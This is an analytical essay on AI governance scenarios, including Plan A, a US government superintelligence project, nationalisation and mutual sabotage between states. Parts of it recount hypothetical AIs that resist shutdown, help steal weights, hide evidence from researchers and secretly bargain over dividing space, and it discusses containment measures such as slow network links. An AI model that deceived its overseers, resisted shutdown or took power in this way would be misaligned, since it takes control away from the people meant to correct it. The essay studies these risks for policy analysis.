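The White House approves the bargain in secret. Other governments hear only about a public treaty that stops AI development. At first they enforce it by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute. The three AIs then design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Elara-3 later helps overthrow authoritarian governments, including China's, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Humans keep Earth and a quarter of space under the bargain, which is enforced by Consensus-1, an AI that no parliament chose.

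### What each change does to the story

Most of what goes right follows from the tie between companies. Competing companies release dangerous models early, so by the time the memo leaks, the public is alarmed and the government already has a law and staff in place. Elaris also has a comparable model, so the president can shut down Agent-4 and the country will still have one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain had to fall back on a much slower replacement.

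Most of what goes wrong follows from Agent-4's resistance. The theft it assists puts China ahead, which leads the president to break up OpenBrain. The release of the weights expands the contest from two countries to dozens, and leads to the attack and the bargain. Without a second company, the United States would have had no Elara-3 to bargain for it, and the same resistance would probably have hurt it more.

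Adding companies raises both the chance that at least one builds a trustworthy AI and the chance that at least one fails to. If each company independently has a 30% chance of success, going from one company to three raises the first chance from 30% to 66% and the second from 70% to 97%. If some succeed and others fail, the outcome depends on whether the trustworthy AIs can contain the rest. An AI that asks permission and obeys the law is at a disadvantage against one that does neither, though it can expect more help from people.

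Besides tying several companies, the new scenario makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive than in *AI 2027*, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the tie. The scenario's main writer concedes that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He also gives little weight to the extra pressure to race, because OpenBrain already used only 3% of its compute for alignment in *AI 2027*. That may understate the danger of a tie, since a company with close rivals is less likely to stop when it finds a problem.

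Kokotajlo finds the shift from upheaval to a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. He accepts that Agent-4 gave in too easily in *AI 2027*.

One reader of the post thought the public wouldn't care about four deaths in a hospital, and guessed that changing policy would take about 10,000. He cited polls in which voters ranked AI as the least important issue. The real order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the US government is willing to take a model offline, but not that voters would demand it. Another reader wanted the scenario to name real companies, because Google might behave differently from Anthropic or OpenAI if it were in the lead.

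A third objected that ownership means little once AIs can take resources for themselves. Someone replied that Consensus-1 would enforce ownership with its own police force. The settlement then depends on Consensus-1 being built as intended, and even the AIs that design it are not entirely confident that it will be.

### Plan A: an agreement to go slowly

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, set in a world where superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed some of the plan's text, the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

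The United States and China have to agree first. In the late 2020s, after several alarming AI releases, an American president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts because it also fears losing control and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. Other countries join later in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but they have little say over the rules.

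The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which they can do because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that tracing would find 98.5% of them. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing, so neither government has to trust the other. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

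In *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, the whole world stops training new models while the governments negotiate. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when AIs are about as able as the most brilliant people, and use those AIs to work on alignment. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. The network connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, which would have blocked Agent-4's escape. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, governments give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

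Companies must disclose nearly everything they learn. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. A company that discovers a better algorithm must publish it, and a consortium of governments decides whether anyone may use it. This removes much of the reward for racing in secret and lets companies in several countries reach a similar level.

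Compute also spreads out. In the plan's projections, as reported in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. Ordinary people receive a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy still roughly doubles every year, so people living through the slowdown would experience it as extraordinary growth.

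The delay can't last indefinitely, because China or the United States could secretly train an AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also make a secret project easier each year, and treaties break down over time. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

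### What happens if someone cheats

Plan A relies on a threat it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. If one country breaks the agreement, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the violator's data centres.

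The threat has to be strong because the plan makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous every year. The plan holds back better algorithms but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought, a research organisation that broadly supports the plan, compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033 (365 days ÷ 5²) and about 14 hours if it failed in 2040 (365 days ÷ 5⁴).

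Inspectors who needed several days to notice cheating might therefore be too late. Even if they noticed at once, the other government might not carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but the United States would then destroy China's, and it might already have copied out its new models. Both countries also keep some chips in storage, in the proportions they had before the deal, so after the destruction China would have about a tenth of America's compute, compared with more than half before. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, and expect the same in return.

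The plan needs China to punish the cheat, but fear of retaliation would stop it from doing so, just as that fear stops each side from striking in nuclear deterrence. China would punish the cheat only if its leaders still believed that racing was likely to end in an AI takeover. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, though a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

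It leans towards freezing the growth of compute and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved too dangerous, but destroying data centres they had already built would be much harder. The drawback is that algorithms leak, so secret projects can get them more easily than they can get chips.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also bargain over exemptions and security guarantees. His criticism is hard to answer because the plan depends on countries agreeing to host military targets.

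The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how each side would see and threaten the other's compute, but gives no procedure for making decisions. If the two governments disagreed about whether an algorithm was safe, they could only negotiate or threaten each other.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would stay private. If a government believed superintelligence was close and dangerous enough to need a deal with China, he argued, it would take over the companies. A candidate who promised nationalisation might also beat one who promised a complicated treaty. The plan depends on several independent companies to keep power spread out, so nationalisation would undermine it even if the treaty held.

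### What the United States could do alone

The AI Futures Project soon reconsidered the order of events. In August 2026 it suggested that domestic rules might come before a deal with China, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The post offers four options, which it would mostly introduce from the simplest to the most demanding:

- The government temporarily bans improvements to the most capable models, for instance by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
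- Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they must publish, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
- Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This could replace the 70% and 25% minimums.
- Independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a limit.

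The post suggests, as an example, limiting the risk to about 1% per month for each of three companies. If the risks were independent, the combined risk over 18 months would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The post doesn't present this as safe. It assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, and estimates that American rules alone could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China.

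None of these options requires China's consent. They would probably slow China as well, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. But without China's cooperation, the United States can't inspect Chinese data centres, set a shared limit on capability or make the threat of destruction mutual. It could force its own companies to publish their algorithms, but doing so alone would give China the research without getting anything in return.

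The post says the government could require American companies to slow down today, with almost no preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site replied that no existing law mentions limits on compute or capability, and that Congress would take too long to pass one. The objection applies less to a short emergency order than to years of detailed regulation, but a president who acted without clear authority would risk lawsuits from the companies.

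### A one-month lead and the freedom to stop

In the competing-AIs scenario, a company with a one-month lead can spend only a month investigating an AI that hides evidence before its rivals catch up. Even Elaris, the most careful of the three companies, drops readable reasoning once it slows development too much. OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 only when the president orders it to.

The nine-month rule would keep the one-month lead but make it worth less, because every American company would be using older AI for its research. Under Plan A the lead would be worth even less, because the leader would have to wait at the shared limit while its rivals read its published methods. A company that stopped for a month to check its AI would lose some sales but could catch up afterwards.

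That freedom would last only as long as the agreement. If Plan A collapsed in 2033 and the intelligence explosion took two weeks, a company with a one-month lead could reach superintelligence before its nearest rival had begun its own intelligence explosion.

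## A government project to build superintelligence

Plan A depends on AI companies staying private and independent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024, doubted that any government would allow this once superintelligence was close. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He offered this mainly as a forecast, but also argued that every alternative was worse.

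### Aschenbrenner's case for The Project

Aschenbrenner's main argument was that no private company could protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. He thought only a government could vet and constantly monitor the researchers, make them work in sealed facilities, restrict their freedom to leave and defend the data centres against attack. He also feared that a chief executive in command of superintelligence could overthrow the government. He trusted courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusted company boards.

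The project was also meant to allow more time for safety work. If competing companies merge, only the country's lead over China matters, and the project can "spend some of our lead" on making its AI safe. Aschenbrenner imagines officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous. A country nine months ahead could do this and still be six months ahead. But in his example, the officials also learn that China has stolen the weights, so they have no lead left. The safety argument therefore holds only if the project can prevent theft.

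He expected the government to act late and suddenly, as it did in the Covid pandemic. The trigger might be an AI that helped novices make bioweapons or hacked critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies. He noted that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but that the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941.

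Aschenbrenner suggested that the project could be a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government rather than an outright nationalisation. It would work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The companies would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Democratic allies could join, and other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

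### How his dates have fared

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported his warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* finds it credible that developers have copied the abilities of leading models by training on their outputs. Neither claim proves that spies stole a key breakthrough. Guards and security clearances also can't prevent copying from outputs, because it works on any model that a company sells to the public.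 The scorecard concludes that if advanced AI is cheap and widespread, concentrating compute brings less advantage and the case for an arms race weakens.

The period in which he expected the project to begin has only just started. In early December 2026 the leading companies were still separate. They had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), no new laws had followed. He expected alarm in Washington, but it was more evident at OpenAI and Anthropic, where many employees thought it was no longer safe to release their strongest internal models.

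### What official documents authorise

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority in government procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

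The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation authorised nothing. Even if Congress adopted it in full, the government would gain money, contracts and priority access to equipment, but not ownership of a company or the power to stop one.

All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it seems to offer little evidence for its AGI proposal. Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered* found no other mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project in the report's 800 pages and said the passage read like an insertion. A journalist at The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare".

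In November 2025 President Trump signed an order that also invoked the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines its supercomputers with federal scientific data. Scientists would use it to train specialised models and automate experiments in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The order told the department to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, by late August 2026. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to a press release from the Department of Energy (2025).

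The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. The order that created it doesn't mention AGI, and companies take part through voluntary agreements. The order requires vetting and security standards for outside users of the mission's platform, but not for researchers who work on a company's own models. It provides no new money, so the programme depends on funds from Congress.

Aschenbrenner's project would cost trillions of dollars, far more than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which each took about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, that share would be $150 billion a year, and spending $1 trillion at that rate would take almost seven years.

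*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps create the race that Aschenbrenner claimed only to predict. The timing of the commission's proposal fits this criticism but doesn't prove it, because people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for AI for years. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject. According to Aalborg University, he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

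### MIRI's four trajectories

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, compares a national project with three alternatives. In the US National Project, the US government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies stay in charge, roughly as they are now. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually halt it, perhaps for decades.

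The team rated each trajectory on four dangers. Lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Trajectory | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

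By these ratings, moving from private development to a national project would reduce misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but it would raise the risks of war and lock-in. The risk of losing control of AI would stay high. The ratings are the team's own judgements and partly reflect its belief that superintelligence built soon would be misaligned by default. Someone more optimistic about alignment would lower the ratings for loss of control, but would still have to address those for war and lock-in.

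The team lists seven ways a national project could fail:

- China catches up.
- Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- Rivals respond with sabotage or war.
- Chips or algorithms turn out to be inadequate.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive advantage, for instance because nuclear deterrence still works.
- Someone uses the project to seize power, or the government can't agree on how to use it.

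The project has to avoid all seven failures to succeed. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, it would have only a 48% chance of success (0.9⁷). But some failures are much worse than others. A project that ran out of chips would waste a lot of money, while a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

MIRI's central objection is that a national lead over China may be too short to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. Aschenbrenner agrees that the problem is unsolved, but in *IIIc. Superalignment*, another chapter of his essay, he calls it solvable. A lead might be enough if solving it takes six months, but MIRI's team thinks it could take decades, which is longer than any plausible lead. The team adds that developers have to move slowly even to notice the problems, so a race would leave them solving only the easiest ones.

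The same team concedes that a merger would have one advantage, which is that a government could stop one project more easily than several. It also admits that its preferred trajectory is difficult to implement and lacks political support. A worldwide halt would require central control of compute, which a government could abuse, so even that trajectory gets a medium rating for lock-in.

### Routes to control without seizure

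A government can gain influence over an AI company without taking it over. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had proposed donating shares to a Public Wealth Fund, while Anthropic stayed out. A small stake brings income but little control, or no control if the shares are non-voting. A golden share carries a veto however small it is. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports that some advocates want governments to hold golden shares for use when public safety is at risk.

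The government can use its leverage as a customer to write security rules into its contracts, as the president does in *AI 2027*, but a company that doesn't need the revenue can refuse them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how heated the conflict over such a refusal can become. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted by Futurism, worried that the dispute was an early "dress rehearsal" for nationalisation.

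The government can use export law even against a company that sells it nothing. Officials can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreigners inside the country, which affects any AI company with foreign customers or staff. An export order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

Security clearances let officials decide who may work on a project. They apply only where the work is classified, so a company normally accepts them as part of a government contract. Congress could go further and classify the research itself, as it did with nuclear weapons design.

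The Defense Production Act is the most coercive of these routes. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. MIRI's team names the Act as a possible way to bring companies into a national project but doesn't work out how. These powers fall well short of owning a company, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *AI 2027* the president avoids this problem by winning over the heads of the companies whose compute he wants.

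These powers are stronger when combined. A government could offer a company a large contract, require clearances for its researchers and hint that export licences would be hard to get if the company refused. The company might then join a national project "voluntarily", in Aschenbrenner's sense, without the government seizing anything.

None of these powers clearly lets the government order a company to stop training a model for its own domestic use. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should have authority to block training as well as releases, and proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't.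 An exemption for small developers would address much of his objection, although safety advocates worry about small models too.

### The nationalisation debate in 2026

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men can't be trusted with it. He attacks a draft bill supported by Anthropic, under which he says regulators would step in only if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He also points out that because the public can't see inside the companies, it can't tell whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors.

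This is a strong argument for inspection but a weaker one for ownership. A government that owned the companies could keep the public just as ignorant by classifying their work. It might also race harder than the companies do. Aschenbrenner wants state control so that America can beat China, and a nationalised company could easily serve his purpose instead of Ackerman's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were built as a government project, though he didn't think this likely. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, which would give the government real power over them if the shares carried votes.

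Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and rejects both because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. He would address the dangers with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

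Thierer's case is persuasive for ordinary products, and his worry about political control of speech applies to any AI that millions of people consult. But he treats slower innovation as a drawback, while many who want state control think AI is advancing too fast. To convince them, he would have to show that general rules could take effect quickly enough in a takeoff.

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation "has already begun". He counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and the allocation of compute as part of it. His examples include the American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and reports that India may take a share in Sarvam AI, which has used publicly funded compute. He warns that a government which is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may stop regulating properly. He therefore recommends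 that public stakes sit in a separate fund with little or no voting power, and that they not protect a company from antitrust or liability law.

Kalash is right that the boundary between state and company has moved. But his definition covers both a subsidy and a veto, and only the veto would help a government in a crisis. The passive stake he recommends would give the government no say over whether a dangerous training run went ahead, and income from the shares could make it less willing to intervene by other means.

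### Running a seized company without its staff

If the government seized an AI company, it would get the weights, the code and any chips the company owned, but not necessarily the staff. The Defense Production Act's power to prioritise defence contracts doesn't cover employment contracts, and the Constitution forbids forced labour. The staff know this gives them leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

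If the company's employees left, the effect would depend on what the government wanted to do. Shutting a company down takes guards and a few administrators. Keeping an existing model running takes some engineers, and cloud providers could supply many of them. Building a better model takes people who know which ideas have already failed and why, and companies don't write all of that down. A project meant to race to superintelligence would also put off some of the people it needed, since some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already want to stop training new models.

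Automated research would eventually solve this problem for the government, but perhaps later than expected. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the research work, *k* times faster than people would, and people do the rest. If a share *s* of the staff stays, research runs at 1 / ((1 − *a*)/*s* + *a*/*k*) times the speed of the full staff without AI. The table assumes that *k* is 100 and nine in ten employees leave.

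| Share of research done by AI | Speed with all staff | Speed with a tenth of the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 50 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

With 90% of the work automated, the departures would still reduce the company's speed by almost nine tenths, because the few people left would hold up everything else. The company would return to its pre-AI pace, while a rival with all its staff moved nine times faster. Even at 99%, it would lose about four fifths of its speed. The staff would lose their leverage only when AI could do practically everything.

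The model leaves out several factors. Losing people would slow the research less if a shortage of chips already limited it, and more if the best researchers left first. The government could also replace some of those who left with staff from the other companies it took over.

*AI 2027* is inconsistent about how much leverage employees have. Losing staff barely slows OpenBrain in May 2027, but in October, when AI does even more of the work, employees' protests are enough to keep the chief executive in place. Aschenbrenner assumes that employees will lose their leverage. In a footnote, he writes that a chief executive could seize power without their help because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president who controlled the company could do the same.

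If a government waited until it no longer needed the staff, spies would probably have stolen the weights already, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted the project to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion. The government would also need people to check whether the AI was misaligned. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own safety researchers find the evidence against Agent-4. A government that had driven such people away would have to rely on what the AI said about itself.

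## Sabotage and attack between rival states

A government that gathered its country's chips and researchers into one project to build superintelligence would alarm its rivals and give them a single target. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage such a project rather than let it succeed. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They call the standoff they foresee Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

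Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state instead disables its rival's AI project before the project can threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could build a more stable arrangement with inspections. MIRI's team rated the risk of war as high in a similar trajectory, which it called Threat of Sabotage.

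### Why a state might attack early

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with sole access to superintelligence to develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps to escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises. Russia, for instance, would not be much reassured if the United States said its AI was only for peaceful use. Rivals would have reason to fear even a well-meaning state's project, because an AI that escaped its owner's control would endanger everyone, including allies. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument by the same three writers, raises the reverse question of how Washington would respond if Beijing were about to build superintelligence first.

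A preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, can look rational. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war. The first state would win a war today with probability 0.5, but only with probability 0.1 once its rival has superintelligence. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, the rival could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a later war and would accept no less in a settlement, so the first state would get at most 0.2. The rival could promise it a larger share, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise once it was stronger.

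In this example, attacking early is worthwhile if the fall in the chance of winning (0.4) is larger than both sides' combined losses from war (0.2). Nuclear war would cause far greater losses, so hardly any shift in power would justify it. Sabotage causes much smaller losses, so a smaller shift could be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It can then sabotage the project covertly, launch open cyberattacks on the data centres and their power supply, and finally strike them physically. The later steps do more damage, but they are harder to deny and more likely to start a war. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks achieve little at first, and the Pentagon is soon planning strikes.

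In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get far enough ahead to justify sabotage or attack, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an AI doing all the research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. That would require AI to speed up research a great deal. If it only tripled the pace, a three-month lead would be worth nine months of progress at the old pace.

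The political scientist James Fearon thinks even a huge lead in AI would change less than people fear. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, with 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, is quite safe from invasion. To end that protection, an AI would have to find every weapon or stop every means of delivery. The defender could respond with decoys, random choices that no AI can predict, and command systems cut off from outside networks. The attacker would have to make an enormously complex plan work the first time, because it couldn't test the plan under real conditions.

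If Fearon is right, a later war would still do the stronger state enormous damage, so it can't safely use its 90% chance of winning. He concludes that the danger of one state getting AGI first justifies neither an all-out race nor a preventive attack. His argument about conquest is persuasive, but it doesn't address the fear of a runaway AI, and he says he has no considered view on that problem. A state with that fear might sabotage a project even if it completely trusted its nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

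Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do. A government might attack because it wrongly expected a rival to escape nuclear deterrence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons why leaders might hold back from sabotaging or attacking a rival's AI project. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and many officials will dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

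### What deterrence needs

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters only if states can see each other's progress, understand what would provoke an attack, and remain able to carry one out. Critics have questioned whether each of these conditions would hold, and a faster takeoff makes all three harder to meet.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks himself edits, argues that states would struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably. In a RAND commentary on the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. AI abilities are harder to measure than missiles are to count, because tests of those abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this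 problem, and that MAIM would reduce it through measures such as tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because two suspicious states would have to agree to the inspections before they could benefit from them.

The faster AI research moves, the less useful late information becomes. If spies take a month to notice a breakthrough and leaders take another month to act, the rival makes 20 months of progress at the old pace if AI has sped up research 10 times, and 100 months if it has sped it up 50 times. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MIRI's David Abecassis argues that fully automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. They reply that most projections say it would take months to years. Their version of MAIM therefore works best in a slower takeoff, and the two-week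 intelligence explosion that could follow a collapse of Plan A in 2033 would be too fast for it to work.

The proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", which means AI that carries out AI research and development entirely by itself. Critics want something more precise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can deter too, and point out that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States responded with nuclear weapons. But everyone would notice a national power cut, whereas research becomes automated gradually and out of public view. An outsider could hardly tell whether AI was doing 90% of it or all of it. A faster takeoff also requires an earlier red line, to leave time for a response. Companies already rely heavily on AI to write their code, so a line drawn early enough might forbid a routine practice.

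Even a clear threat might fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. The objection is weaker if the threat covers only fully automated research, because a state that stopped short of that could keep its data centres and sell ordinary AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would still help if a rival ignored it, since the rival would have to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. In that case, however, MAIM would slow the rival down but not deter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect deterrence to delay the most advanced AI without halting progress permanently.

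AI projects are easy to attack today. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that few suppliers can make the necessary hardware. Under MAIM, states should keep their projects vulnerable, because a rival may see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. They could also build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

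This conflicts with the case for a government project, which Aschenbrenner made largely because he thought companies couldn't keep out Chinese spies. The guards and network defences that stop spies would often stop saboteurs too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to everything except missiles, rivals could threaten only a missile attack, and a crisis would be much more dangerous.

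Other RAND researchers prefer protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience would discourage an attack by a state that merely wanted to slow its competitor. But it could encourage an attack by a state that feared for its survival, because that state would see its last chance to act disappearing.

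A faster takeoff makes sabotage more tempting, because the leading state loses more progress with each month of delay. But that state could use its improving AI to strengthen its defences, perhaps within weeks. If a rival waited for better evidence, milder forms of sabotage might no longer work, and it would have to choose between giving up and launching missiles.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed harms stability. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows which capabilities the others have, and argues that a faster, more transparent race could give states clearer expectations. Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that greater speed makes this worse. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which a race tends to reduce.

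### The three dangers of a race, and whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think a race would put both superpowers at risk of being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. American officials who assume that a faster race favours the United States may therefore be wrong.

Besides tempting a state to attack early, a race makes war more likely by making it harder for leaders to tell who would win. Two governments could each go to war expecting victory, for example if one didn't know that hackers had already entered its systems. The race would also encourage states to automate military decisions, which leaves less time to correct a mistake. A weaker nuclear power might even let AI decide when to launch. Taiwan's chip factories are another risk, because China claims the island.

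Racing leaves less time and money for alignment research and makes cooperation on it harder. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Moving faster can reduce a country's risk of being overtaken, but it raises everyone's risk of losing control of AI.

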